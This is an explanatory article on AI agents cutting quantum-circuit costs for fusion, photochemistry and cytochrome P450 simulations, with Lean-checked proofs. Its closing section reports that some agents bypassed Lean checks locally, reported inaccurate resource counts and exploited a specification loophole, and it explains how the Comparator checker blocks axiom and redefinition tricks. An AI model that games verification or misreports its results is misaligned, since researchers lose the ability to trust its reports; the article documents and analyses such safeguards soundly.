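These figures are averages over the ten durations. The longest runs, which a machine would also have to complete, need about 1.9 × 10¹¹ T gates each. All 500 runs together need about 5.3 × 10¹³.

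### What a result would give fusion research

The 500 runs would produce one stopping power, for one speed of the alpha particle in fuel at one density and temperature. That is far too little to feed directly into a simulation of an implosion, so such results are more likely to be used as benchmarks. Researchers calibrate the fast models with average-field calculations, and a handful of trustworthy values could show how far off those calculations are. Rubin and colleagues suggest that a much smaller system, with 28 electrons and the alpha particle, could serve this purpose with roughly a hundredth of the gates. Google's agents didn't work on that version, which seems a pity, since it might be useful sooner.

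The quantum calculation would still use some of the approximations. It would start from an average-field description of the hot electrons, because preparing their exact thermal state is probably too hard even for a quantum computer. Its advantage would be in simulating how the electrons move once the alpha particle arrives.

Google also chose the smallest of the three systems in the baseline paper. For a proton moving through deuterium at ten times the density, Rubin and colleagues' design needs 33,038 logical qubits and, by the same formula, about 290 times as many gates. Fuel at the moment of fusion is even denser, around 100 times as dense as water by Baczewski's rough figures.

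Stopping power is also only one of many things fusion designers need to know. They have to model, for example, how the lasers heat the target, how X-rays carry energy away and how the fuel mixes with its shell. Baczewski, who was working on the algorithm himself, concluded in 2022 that quantum computers would not uniquely enable fusion energy but "might help solve very specific niche problems along the way". A 12-fold saving doesn't obviously change that conclusion.

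Besides their use in fusion research, calculations of stopping power help the US government maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. They take up tens to hundreds of millions of processor-hours a year on US government supercomputers, according to *Sandia and Google unleash new possibilities in quantum computing*, a 2024 Sandia National Laboratories article about the baseline study. In the article, Alina Kononov, a co-author of the study, described quantum hardware as "still very far from what we would need" for these calculations.

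### What quantum computers have done for fusion so far

Existing quantum computers have been used on a different part of the fusion problem. IBM (2026) announced in July that scientists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Cleveland Clinic and IBM had calculated nine molecular configurations of FLiBe, a molten salt of fluorine, lithium and beryllium. IBM described this as the first known calculation of a fusion material on a quantum computer.

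The salt matters because most designs for fusion power plants need tritium as fuel, and tritium is extremely rare in nature. A plant could surround its reactor with FLiBe, so that neutrons from the fusion reactions turn lithium in the salt into new tritium. To choose the best mix for the salt, engineers need to know how it behaves and holds tritium under intense heat and radiation. The nine configurations, each a small cluster of the salt, are an early step towards finding this out.

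The method is also very different from Google's. The team divided the work between a quantum processor and ordinary computers, and didn't need a fault-tolerant machine. IBM says that such calculations are hard to scale up on classical computers alone, but that concerns larger clusters and doesn't establish that these nine needed a quantum processor. The calculations concern the supply of tritium, not what alpha particles do inside a burning pellet, so they don't bear on whether the fuel will ignite.

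## Photochemistry: one femtosecond of a light-driven molecule

The fusion simulation could keep its protons still because the alpha particle passes before they move much. In a molecule that has just absorbed light, the motions of the nuclei and electrons affect each other, so the quantum computer has to simulate both. Google's agents reduced the computation this requires for a 47-atom molecule by a factor of 8.22, from 4.98 × 10¹⁵ to 6.06 × 10¹⁴. Most of the reduction in the number of steps seems to come from a mismatch of units, and without it the overall reduction would be closer to a factor of 4. Both figures are for simulating a single femtosecond, in which the nuclei barely move.

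### Why the nuclei have to be quantum particles

Chemists usually calculate a molecule's behaviour in two stages. First they fix the nuclei in place, find the energy of the electrons, and repeat this for other arrangements of the nuclei. Then they use these energies to work out how the nuclei move, often treating them as classical particles. Separating the motion of the nuclei from that of the electrons is called the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. It usually works because even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the nuclei move slowly enough for the electrons to adjust.

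Light can put the electrons into a higher energy state, which has its own landscape. As the nuclei move, they may reach a place where the landscapes of two states come close together. *A Photochemical Reaction in Different Theoretical Representations* explains that the motion of the nuclei can switch the electrons from one state to the other there, and the approximation fails. The places where two landscapes touch are called conical intersections. According to *Time-resolved X-ray and XUV based spectroscopic methods for nonadiabatic processes in photochemistry* (Schnappinger, Jadoun and colleagues, 2022), electrons and nuclei move on comparable timescales near these points, and what happens there determines which products form.

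Near a conical intersection, a molecule can be in a superposition of two electronic states, with its nuclei moving differently in each. Protons are also light enough to tunnel through energy barriers that a classical particle would have to climb. Methods that treat nuclei as classical particles struggle with both effects. Eklund, Tikku and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* that ordinary computers can simulate the full quantum motion only for the smallest molecules. More sophisticated methods can handle larger molecules, but in the worst case the computation they need still grows exponentially with the molecule's size.

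Better simulations could help researchers who study solar energy conversion or photocatalysis, which uses light to drive chemical reactions. Both depend heavily on whether the absorbed energy goes into the useful reaction or is lost as heat.

### The molecule and its baseline

Google's molecule, C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, is modelled on ones that chemists have proposed for harvesting sunlight. In such molecules, light sets off the transfer of an electron, and protons move along with it. The simulation includes 47 nuclei and 187 electrons, 234 particles in all. Each has three coordinates of 8 bits, so storing the molecule takes

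234 × 3 × 8 = 5,616 logical qubits.

The agents' circuit uses 6,033 qubits, of which 417 are scratch qubits. The other 93% represent the molecule, which left the agents little room to reduce the total.

The baseline comes from *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026) by Pocrnic, Loaiza and colleagues, a team mostly from the Canadian quantum computing company Xanadu. They estimated that simulating one femtosecond would take 6,198 logical qubits and 2.73 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates, with a spacetime volume of 6.77 × 10¹⁵. Google's researchers then used a later result by two members of the same team to lower the spacetime volume.

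That result concerns the number of walk steps. As in the fusion circuit, this number depends on λt, where λ is the sum of the weights' sizes and t is the simulated time. The older proof guaranteed the required accuracy only after about 1.36λt steps. *Improved constant factors for qubitized Hamiltonian simulation* (Pocrnic and Motlagh, 2026) proves that little more than λt steps are enough for long simulations. The steps themselves don't change, but for this molecule their number falls from 12.1 million to 8.93 million, which lowers the baseline estimate to 4.98 × 10¹⁵. Measured against the original estimate, the agents' reduction would have been about 11-fold.

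C₂₃H₂₀N₃O is the largest of the five systems that Pocrnic and colleagues examined. For the reaction of ozone with ethene, their original circuit needs 1,341 qubits and about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ T gates per femtosecond. Its spacetime volume is about a fourteenth of that of the agents' improved circuit for C₂₃H₂₀N₃O. If the agents had worked on one of the smaller reactions, they might have produced a circuit that would be useful on an earlier quantum computer.

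### Three changes to each step

Each walk step applies the forces between all pairs of particles in superposition. Three changes account for almost all of the reduction in T gates per step.

**Copying coordinates.** The circuit has one set of gates for calculating the force between two particles, so it has to bring each pair's coordinates to those gates. The baseline swaps them into fixed positions and later swaps them back, using the same number of gates each time. The agents' circuit instead copies the coordinates into scratch qubits and leaves the originals in place. (An unknown quantum state can't be copied, but a circuit can copy the bit values within each branch of a superposition.) The machine then clears the copy by measuring the scratch qubits in a way that doesn't reveal the coordinates, and corrects the sign changes left by the measurement. Copying takes 24,194 T gates, and clearing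 takes 908.

This idea reduced the computing resources needed by 34%, the largest single reduction during the search. One team proposed it at a conference, and another refined it and proved that it worked.

**Finding 1/r.** The energy of a pair of particles depends on 1/r, where r is the distance between them. The baseline finds 1/r by counting the whole numbers m below some large number M for which m × r is less than M. The share that qualify is about 1/r. The circuit tests all values of m in superposition, comparing squares to avoid a square root, but the test requires multiplying two long numbers.

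The agents' circuit replaces that multiplication with comparisons and a table:

1. It calculates r² and finds which of a set of intervals contains it. The position within the interval is a number x between 0 and 1.
2. It compares x with three scratch registers, each in an equal superposition of values between 0 and 1, and counts how many are smaller than x. Call the count k.
3. It looks up the coefficient w for that interval and that k in a table of 512 entries.

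The average over all branches of the superposition is

(1 − x)³w₀ + 3x(1 − x)²w₁ + 3x²(1 − x)w₂ + x³w₃.

This is a cubic polynomial in x, and the table's coefficients make it closely approximate 1/r. If x is 0.2, for example, the four coefficients have weights of 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008. The comparisons produce these weights, so the circuit never has to calculate powers of x.

**Weighting nuclei by charge.** A carbon nucleus attracts an electron six times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus at the same distance. To represent this, the baseline prepares a superposition with unequal weights, which takes many gates. The agents' circuit prepares equal branches and uses simple logic to assign one to each hydrogen nucleus, six to each carbon, seven to each nitrogen and eight to the oxygen. Earlier papers had proposed this method for nuclei, and the agents used it for every weight in the sum.

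| Part of a walk step | T gates, baseline | T gates, new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing coordinates to the force calculation | 46,800 | 25,102 |
| Preparing charges and other weights | 22,500 | 1,256 |
| Finding 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 |
| Everything else | about 900 | 774 |
| Total | about 90,000 | 30,192 |

### Fewer steps, and a problem with the units

The new circuit also takes fewer steps, 3,326,847 instead of 8,930,416. Including some one-time operations, it uses 100,444,225,133 T gates in total. The 8.22-fold saving is the product of three ratios: about 2.98 for the T gates per step, 2.68 for the number of steps and 1.03 for the qubits.

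The number of steps fell because λ fell from 216,000 to 80,450 in atomic units. Shirobokov and colleagues attribute the new value to a shift in the potential energy and to "evaluating the 1-norm at L = 44 Å", where the 1-norm is λ and L is the width of the simulated box.

Pocrnic and colleagues also list the width as 44 Å, but their published λ doesn't match it. Their formula takes lengths in bohr, the atomic unit of length, which is about 0.53 Å. The results for the two possible readings of "44" are:

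| Box width | λ from forces | λ from motion | Total λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 bohr | 169,100 | 46,900 | 216,000 |
| 44 Å (83.15 bohr) | 89,500 | 13,100 | 102,600 |

Only 44 bohr gives the published 216,000. Likewise, the published λ of 18,800 for the reaction of ammonia and boron trifluoride follows only if the listed width of 22 Å is really 22 bohr. There seems to be a unit error in either the calculation or the table's label.

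Google's specification uses a 44 Å box, so the baseline and the new circuit seem to be for boxes of different sizes. The larger box has a coarser grid, which makes λ about 2.1 times smaller even with no change to the circuit. If the baseline were also calculated at 44 Å, its figure would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The new circuit's figure would still be 6.06 × 10¹⁴, a reduction of about 3.9-fold, which seems a fairer measure of what the agents achieved.

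### How long a real reaction lasts

One femtosecond is a convenient unit for comparing circuits, but it is much too short for a chemical reaction. Even a hydrogen molecule, which has the lightest nuclei, takes about 8 femtoseconds to vibrate once.

The movement of a proton within a molecule that has absorbed light is among the fastest reactions in chemistry. It often takes less than 100 femtoseconds, according to *Modern Theoretical Approaches to Modeling the Excited-State Intramolecular Proton Transfer* (Jankowska and Sobolewski, 2021). *Exploring Excited State Proton Transfer Dynamics upon Ultraviolet Excitation* (Kaul, Benny and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30 femtoseconds in one compound. Taking a proton from a solvent can be far slower. In *Ultrafast solvent-to-solute proton transfer mediated by intermolecular coherent vibrations* (Jarupula, Mao and Yong, 2026), a molecule took a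 proton from the surrounding methanol in 2.2 picoseconds (2,200 femtoseconds), then returned to its lowest electronic state within 31 picoseconds.

The cost grows in proportion to the simulated time. If Google's molecule had to be followed for as long as these reactions last, the new circuit would need roughly:

| Simulated time | T gates | Spacetime cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ |
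| 30 femtoseconds | 3.0 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 femtoseconds | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.2 picoseconds | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 31 picoseconds | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |

An application-scale machine, with about 10¹¹ T gates, could therefore simulate one femtosecond. One at the top of Google's range, with 3 × 10¹¹, could simulate three. A realistic simulation would cover 100 femtoseconds, about 100 times as long as the typical machine of this class could manage, so the photochemistry result is much further from practical use than its place beside the fusion result suggests. The estimates in the last two rows are also too low for the methanol experiment, because a simulation would have to include some of the solvent.

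Chemists would also learn little from a single run, because it ends with a measurement of one arrangement of the atoms and they usually want to know how often a reaction happens. Estimating that frequency to within about 5 percentage points by simple repetition would take around 100 runs. Google's estimate and the baseline both leave out preparing the molecule's initial state and reading out the result, though Shirobokov and colleagues expect the preparation to add little.

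Eklund and colleagues, including researchers from Google Quantum AI, estimated the resources needed for a whole calculation, from preparation to measurement. The calculation would find the probability that light breaks up various small molecules found in the atmosphere, with an error of at most 0.095. It would take 3,000 to 8,000 logical qubits and 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ Toffoli gates, or 4 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁶ T gates. Even the low end is about 400 times as many T gates as in Google's one-femtosecond circuit.

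### Correctness on states that can't occur

The agents might have found a larger saving if the specification had been less strict. It requires the circuit to be accurate for every state that the qubits can represent. Most of those states are physically impossible, because they break the rule that swapping two electrons with the same spin must flip the sign of the quantum state.

The fusion specification required accuracy only for states that obey the rule, which allowed the agents' biggest saving on that problem. The photochemistry specification was stricter, and the same trick would have violated it. Shirobokov and colleagues chose the stricter requirement to match the baseline, and they acknowledge that agents "cannot optimize beyond" the specifications they receive.

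A looser specification could plausibly help a lot, since forces between particles make up nearly 90% of this molecule's λ in the 44 Å box. But the fusion trick also made each step longer, and it might work less well here, where the nuclei move too. No one will know whether the trick helps this molecule, or by how much, until someone repeats the search with only physical states required.

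## Enzymes: the energy levels of cytochrome P450

The cytochrome P450 problem needs far less computation than the fusion and photochemistry simulations, because the nuclei stay in fixed positions and the quantum computer only has to find the electrons' possible energies. Google's agents cut the spacetime cost by a factor of 2.49, to 4.37 × 10¹¹, which is small enough for a medium-term machine. But ordinary computers can probably already solve the version Google used.

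### How P450 enzymes break down medicines

Cytochrome P450 enzymes contain a heme, a flat ring of atoms with iron at its centre. They help the body get rid of foreign chemicals, most often by inserting an oxygen atom between a carbon and a hydrogen, which prepares the molecule for further breakdown. Humans have 57 versions of the enzyme, and two of them process more than 70% of all drugs, according to *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450 on today's classical computers* (Goings, White and colleagues, 2022).

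These enzymes can clear a medicine from the body too quickly, and two medicines can interfere with each other through them. Drug designers therefore often treat P450s as "anti-targets", proteins that a new drug should not interact with. The term appears in *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (Caesura, Cortes and colleagues, 2025), a study by the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

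The enzyme passes through at least eight intermediate forms each time it processes a drug molecule. The form that attacks the drug is Compound I, in which the iron is bonded to a single oxygen atom on one side and a sulphur atom from the protein on the other. Compound I has three unpaired electrons, whose spins can each point up or down. The state is a quartet if all three spins line up and a doublet if one opposes the other two. In a third state, the sextet, five electrons are unpaired.

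The doublet and quartet have almost the same energy. In the largest calculation by Goings and colleagues, the doublet was lower by only 0.02 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), while the sextet was 42.7 kcal/mol higher. Thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so both lower states would be present. Compound I can react in either state, and chemists need the energies of both to work out how easily it reacts with a given drug.

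### Why approximate methods disagree

Density functional theory is the most common method and the basis of the average-field calculations in fusion research. It has many versions, which give different orders for the spin states.

Coupled cluster theory, a more accurate method, starts from one arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections. Goings and colleagues compared it with the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), which can handle mixtures of many arrangements. The two methods agreed to within 0.1 kcal/mol on the gap between the sextet and quartet states. For the doublet, DMRG consistently gave a much lower energy than coupled cluster, because no single arrangement describes that state well.

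DMRG has a different weakness, because it is practical only for an "active space", a limited set of orbitals (the states an electron can occupy in the molecule). Electrons lower their energy slightly by avoiding one another, and much of this effect, called dynamic correlation, comes from hundreds of orbitals outside the active space. Goings and colleagues estimated this effect with a standard correction, which in some active spaces made the *sextet* the lowest state. They couldn't tell whether this result was real or came from the approximations.

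### The task

Google's version has 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. Each orbital can hold one electron of each spin, so 116 qubits are enough to record which places are occupied. The doublet has about 6 × 10³² possible arrangements.

The circuit has to find every energy within 0.1 hartree of the lowest, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 1 millihartree. A hartree is the atomic unit of energy, and a millihartree is about 0.63 kcal/mol. Earlier estimates were for circuits that had to find only the lowest energy, but Shirobokov and colleagues point out that a circuit with no gates could pass that test if its designer already knew the answer and wrote it into the formula that converts measurements into energies. No constant answer can be right across a range of 0.1 hartree, which is also wide enough to include the sextet.

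The method is phase estimation. As in the other two simulations, the circuit repeats a walk step that contains the Hamiltonian H. If the electrons have a definite energy, each step only shifts the phase of their state, by an amount that depends on the energy. The shifts add up over many steps, and the machine reads the total from a separate register of 16 qubits. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of steps.

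### From 2022 to the new circuit

Goings and colleagues made the first estimate for this active space, 7.8 billion Toffoli gates. Their algorithm compresses the table of interactions between electrons with a method called tensor hypercontraction.

Caesura and colleagues reduced λ, the sum of the weights in H, from 389 to 131 hartrees. Their circuit only has to be correct for states with exactly 63 electrons, so they could add terms to H that are zero for those states and choose them to make λ smaller. The agents' biggest saving in the fusion problem similarly relied on allowing errors for states that don't matter.

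A few weeks later, Low, King and colleagues (2025), in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification*, found a way to get the same precision in the energy from a less precise measurement. They calculate a lower bound on the energy, then measure the square root of the energy's height above that bound. If the height is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, its square root is 0.1. Measuring the root as 0.1 ± 0.005 gives a height of 0.01 ± 0.001, so the measurement can be five times coarser than the answer.

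| Estimate | Logical qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goings and colleagues, 2022 | 1,434 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| Caesura and colleagues, 2025 | 999 | 6.8 × 10⁹ | 6.8 × 10¹² |
| Low and colleagues, 2025 | 1,150 | 1.96 × 10⁹ | 2.26 × 10¹² |
| Google's baseline, 2026 | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| The agents' circuit, 2026 | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 4.37 × 10¹¹ |

The T-gate counts in the first three rows assume four T gates per Toffoli gate, and the qubit count for Caesura and colleagues covers only the machine's memory. With those caveats, human researchers reduced the quantum resources required about 40-fold before the agents started, and the agents' further 2.49-fold reduction brings the total to about 100-fold.

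Google could have advertised a larger number. Measured against the best published estimate, the saving is

2.26 × 10¹² / 4.37 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5.2.

But about half of that was available from ideas already in the literature. Google's baseline includes these ideas so that the agents get credit only for what they added. For example, the published circuit loads all the angles for a set of rotations at once, while the baseline loads them in three batches and reuses the same qubits. This and related changes cut the qubits from 1,150 to 481 but increased the Toffoli gates per step by about 20%. Google's researchers also corrected an inconsistency in the published estimate, which had taken two energies from slightly different versions of H and so overstated the number of steps. Extending the task from one energy to the whole range added less than 1%.

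The T gates follow from dividing each cost by its number of qubits:

- Baseline: 1.087 × 10¹² / 481 ≈ 2.26 × 10⁹
- New circuit: 4.365 × 10¹¹ / 333 ≈ 1.31 × 10⁹

Multiplying the number of walk steps by the T gates per step gives the same totals. The baseline takes about 49,100 steps of 46,068 T gates each, and the new circuit takes 47,487 steps that average about 27,600. The 2.49-fold reduction combines 1.67 times fewer T gates per step, 1.44 times fewer qubits and 3% fewer steps.

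The new circuit uses 3.5 times fewer qubits than the published one but only 1.5 times fewer T gates, so most of the five-fold reduction comes from needing a smaller machine. The running time would fall by only about a third.

### One qubit per term

Each term of H acts on one of 319 combinations of the 58 orbitals. To apply a term, the circuit performs 57 rotations that turn the combination into a single orbital, acts on that orbital, and reverses the rotations. Every combination has its own 57 angles, each 13 bits long, so the circuit needs a way to supply the right angles for each term.

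The baseline stores the number of the chosen combination in binary and looks up its angles in a table. It fetches 19 angles at a time, which takes a register of 19 × 13 = 247 qubits. The agents' circuit stores the choice differently, so it has no such register.

Suppose there are only eight combinations, numbered 0 to 7, and the circuit has selected number 5. Binary encoding stores this number in three qubits, set to 101. "One-hot" encoding uses eight qubits, one for each combination, and sets only the qubit for number 5 to 1. Now suppose that a particular bit of a particular angle should be 1 for combinations 2, 5 and 6, and 0 for the rest. Computing that bit from the binary number takes AND operations, and therefore T gates. The circuit can compute the same bit from the one-hot register by adding up the qubits for 2, 5 and 6, which takes only Clifford gates and no T gates.

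The drawback of a one-hot register is the number of qubits. A step applies the rotations in two stages, and the first covers 290 combinations, so a pure one-hot register would need 290 qubits, more than the 247 it replaces. The agents' register has 145 qubits, one for each pair of combinations, and one more qubit records which of the pair is meant. Building it takes 296 T gates. The circuit then needs about one AND operation for each bit of each angle, but the baseline already needs one per bit to switch the rotation on and off.

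Shirobokov and colleagues report that Caesura and colleagues had already suggested mixing the one-hot encoding with binary, after trying one-hot and finding it narrowly worse because of the extra qubits. The agents worked out a mixture that improves the algorithm, used it a second time to look up the weights of the terms, and proved that the result is correct. The two uses account for 96% of the T gates saved per step.

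| Part of a walk step | T gates, baseline | T gates, new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and their angles | 37,688 | 23,636 |
| Preparing the weights of the terms | 6,920 | 2,862 |
| Swapping the two spins | 928 | 464 |
| Decoding the chosen term | 264 | 440 |
| Total | 45,800 | 27,402 |

The new figures are for the form of the step that makes up most of the run. The table leaves out a few hundred T gates of other overhead per baseline step.

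An ordinary calculation slightly reduced the number of steps. The square-root method needs fewer steps when the energies are closer to the floor, so a better upper limit on the lowest energy helps. The agents found one by combining 3,000 arrangements of the electrons, and Lean checked the energy of the combination.

The specification fixed the compressed form of H, so the agents couldn't look for a better one. That may be why this is the smallest of the three savings, since much of the earlier progress came from better compression.

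### Can ordinary computers already do this?

In 2022, Goings and colleagues used DMRG, a classical method, on 43 orbitals of cytochrome P450. They estimated that a careful calculation on 58 orbitals might take about a month, with no guarantee that it would be accurate enough. They concluded that quantum computers could have a substantial advantage on this enzyme when high accuracy matters.

Two years later, Menczer, van Damme and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method*, ran the 58-orbital calculation on a single computer with eight graphics processors. They estimated the gap between the doublet and quartet at about 0.1 millihartree, with a numerical error of around a tenth of that. Shirobokov and colleagues accept that DMRG now "converges" this active space. They defend the problem as a standard benchmark and argue that the same circuit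 improvements will apply to the larger active spaces needed to settle the order of the spin states.

However, DMRG can settle on a higher-energy state and still pass strict convergence tests. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) checked published DMRG energies for smaller versions of the enzyme. They used a method whose energy can never be below the true lowest one, so if it finds an energy lower than a published one, the published energy was too high. Two of the published energies were too high by at least 31.8 and 22.1 millihartrees, for active spaces of just 23 and 31 orbitals.

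This weakens confidence in the 58-orbital result, but it doesn't help the case for quantum computers much. Koh and colleagues repeated the two DMRG calculations on ordinary computers and got the lower energies, which agreed with their other method to within 0.5 millihartree. The earlier calculations had failed because of how they searched for the answer.

Koh and colleagues also compared prices, estimating that a quantum computer would take 0.87 days to solve the 58-orbital problem with a circuit of the size Low and colleagues proposed. At $7,000 an hour, that comes to about $146,000. Amazon charges that rate to reserve a machine with 36 physical qubits, but the calculation would need millions, so the estimate strongly favors the quantum computer. Even so, the ordinary calculation was at least five times cheaper, at less than about $29,000.

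The figure for ordinary computers is extrapolated from a 58-orbital run that didn't converge. The run used about 2,340 processor-hours, worth less than $100, and the estimated remaining correction was 12.6 millihartrees, against a target of 1.6.

The comparison predates the agents' circuit, which uses fewer T gates. If running time is proportional to the number of T gates, this circuit would reduce the cost of the quantum calculation to about $97,000. If the hourly price also fell in proportion to the number of logical qubits, the cost would be about $28,000, close to the upper limit for the ordinary calculation. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the starting price was already far too low, so a 2.49-fold saving probably doesn't change which method is cheaper for this problem.

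Something similar has happened to the field's other favourite benchmark, FeMoco, the part of a bacterial enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) predicts its lowest energy with ordinary computers, with an estimated uncertainty of around 1 kcal/mol. Koh and colleagues suggest looking for quantum advantage in other problems, such as how electrons move over time. The fusion and photochemistry circuits tackle such problems, but they need far larger machines.

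### What the energies leave undone for drug design

The new circuit wouldn't show whether the doublet or the quartet has the lower energy, because its permitted error of 1 millihartree is about ten times the gap that Menczer and colleagues found between them. Reducing the error to 0.05 millihartree would take about 20 times as many steps, or roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁰ T gates. The compression of H would also have to improve, since its estimated error is 0.28 millihartree. Even an exact answer for 58 orbitals would leave out the rest of the dynamic correlation, which can change which state is lower.

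Simulating more orbitals takes much more computation. Goings and colleagues estimated that simulating all of the roughly 500 orbitals in their model would take about 9,000 logical qubits and 1.5 trillion Toffoli gates. Later methods would reduce these requirements, but the T gates in the new circuit are equivalent to only about 330 million Toffoli gates. The usual shortcut is to solve a small active space and correct the result, but the correction needs detailed information about the electrons, which DMRG provides and phase estimation doesn't.

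The simulation also doesn't include a drug. Goings and colleagues modeled the heme and the groups attached to its iron, without the surrounding protein or water. To predict how fast the enzyme breaks down a drug, chemists need the reaction's energy barrier, the difference between the energy when the drug is in place and the energy at the highest-energy point of the reaction. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of ten. If each of the two energies had an independent error of 1 millihartree, the predicted rate would typically be off by a factor of about four.

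Langkabel, Tarocco and colleagues (2026), in *exa-dmrg*, attempted this calculation on ordinary hardware for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors have to control carefully. They used 50 orbitals, 32 graphics processors and a model that included the drug and the electric charges of the protein. Their barrier of 38.5 kcal/mol has a numerical uncertainty of only 0.6, but it is too high to fit the experimental evidence. They blame missing dynamic correlation, which they think even larger active spaces won't recover, and they plan to estimate it separately with coupled cluster theory. If they are right, there is less reason to hope that better circuits will help by handling larger active spaces, because solving the active space more exactly wouldn't fix the main error.

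Phase estimation also needs a good starting state, because the chance of getting the lowest energy in a run depends on how closely the starting state resembles the true lowest-energy state. For a smaller model of the enzyme, *Enhancing initial state overlap through orbital optimization* (2024) puts that chance at 53% for a simple starting state and 58% for an improved one, so a calculation would take about two runs on average. Google's estimate covers one run and leaves out preparing the starting state, as the earlier estimates did.

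Drug designers would need many more runs than that. Molecules at body temperature constantly change shape, and Caesura and colleagues say that predicting their average behaviour usually takes around a million energy calculations, each finished in seconds or less. On the machine that Goings and colleagues assumed, the new circuit would take about three hours per run, so a million runs would take roughly 350 years.

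## What the computer-checked proofs cover and what they leave out

Nobody can run the fusion, photochemistry or P450 circuits, so the case for them rests on proofs in Lean. The proofs make it very unlikely that a circuit violates its specification or needs more T gates than Google claims. They don't cover the baselines, the hardware or the physics behind each specification. The most serious doubt about the results, the apparent unit mismatch in the photochemistry comparison, concerns a baseline.

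### Why testing isn't enough

These circuits would be hard to test even on a large enough quantum computer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *QEDIA* that programmers can't pause a quantum program and look at intermediate values, as they do with ordinary software, because measuring a quantum state generally changes it and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Checking the final answer is also hard, since no ordinary computer can calculate the exact stopping power for comparison.

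An ordinary computer could simulate a circuit for a few particles, but some mistakes appear only at full size. For example, the fusion circuit stores each component of the electrons' total momentum in 14 qubits. With 13, it would work for up to 132 electrons but could overflow with 218.

### What Lean proves instead

Google's Lean library represents a quantum program as a sequence of gates, measurements, branches and loops. A claim about a program has the form "if this condition holds at the start, that condition must hold at the end." The proof works backwards from the end condition to derive what must be true before each step.

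A condition in a quantum program has a value between 0 and 1, rather than being either true or false as in an ordinary program. Suppose the end condition is "the qubit is 1" and the last gate turns a 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. If the qubit was 0 before that gate, the condition has a value of 0.5, the probability of measuring 1.

For the fusion and photochemistry simulations, the agents had to prove that

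‖circuit's final state − correct final state‖ ≤ 0.01

for every starting state the specification covers, ignoring an overall phase that no measurement can detect. The bars stand for the length of the difference between the two states, each treated as an arrow of length 1. The limit guarantees that the probability of any measurement result is off by at most one percentage point. The fusion proof covers every arrangement of the 216 protons, every way of dividing the electrons between the two spins, and every starting momentum of the alpha particle up to a set limit. No series of tests could do that.

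The Lean proofs also verify the circuit's T-gate count. Where later gates depend on a measurement, the count uses the branch with more T gates. Scratch qubits all start at 0, so the circuit has to prepare any special helper states itself, and the count includes the T gates used to prepare them.

A verified circuit isn't always a list of gates that a machine could run. The photochemistry circuit includes more than 3.3 million rotations, one for nearly every walk step. The agents proved that suitable angles exist and how many T gates are enough to approximate them, but nobody has calculated the angles. Shirobokov and colleagues note that a known method could, in theory, calculate them in a reasonable time, and that the baseline's angles haven't been calculated either.

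### How the external checker works

Lean's official manual, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. For high-risk cases of this kind it recommends a program called Comparator, which it calls the "gold standard". Google used this program, which works roughly as follows:

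1. It builds the researchers' specification and the agents' submission separately, in a sandbox that restricts what the agents' code can change.
2. It compares the theorems and all the definitions they depend on. If an agent has redefined the T-gate count to leave out some gates, the submission fails.
3. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, outside a permitted list.
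4. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step.

Without the third check, an agent could assume as an axiom that its circuit is correct and finish the proof in one line. Even an axiom added in good faith is a problem. Rute (2025) wrote in a Lean discussion forum that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

Users still have to trust Lean's logic, its kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. They also have to trust that the people who wrote the theorem made no mistake, which seems by far the weakest point.

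The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* also warns about tasks that ask for an object as well as a proof. In its example, a solver must fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the blank is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven statement about prime numbers. A solver can instead write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore says such solutions always need another check, possibly by a human.

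Google's tasks are of this type because they leave the circuit and its cost blank. Google also requires the proved cost to match a stated number, so an agent can't fill in "whatever this circuit costs". For the circuit itself, Shirobokov and colleagues say that researchers need to review only the specification. This claim goes further than the documentation, and relying on it is safe only if the specification has no loopholes.

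### Loopholes in the specifications

The specifications had loopholes. Some agents bypassed Lean's checks on their own machines or reported inaccurate resource requirements, but the external checker and criticism from other teams caught these problems. The checker can't catch a loophole in the specification because it assumes the specification is correct.

One loophole let agents lower the official resource count without improving the circuit, because of how a specification counted Toffoli gates. The researchers and teams closed it by revising the specification. The specifications for the three simulations now require agents to break every Toffoli gate into Clifford and T gates, so Toffoli gates are no longer counted separately. The correctness proof covers the resulting circuit.

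The energy range in the P450 specification also rules out a circuit with no gates that always outputs the known answer. Such a circuit could pass only if the range were at most 2 millihartrees wide, and Google's range is 100 millihartrees wide.

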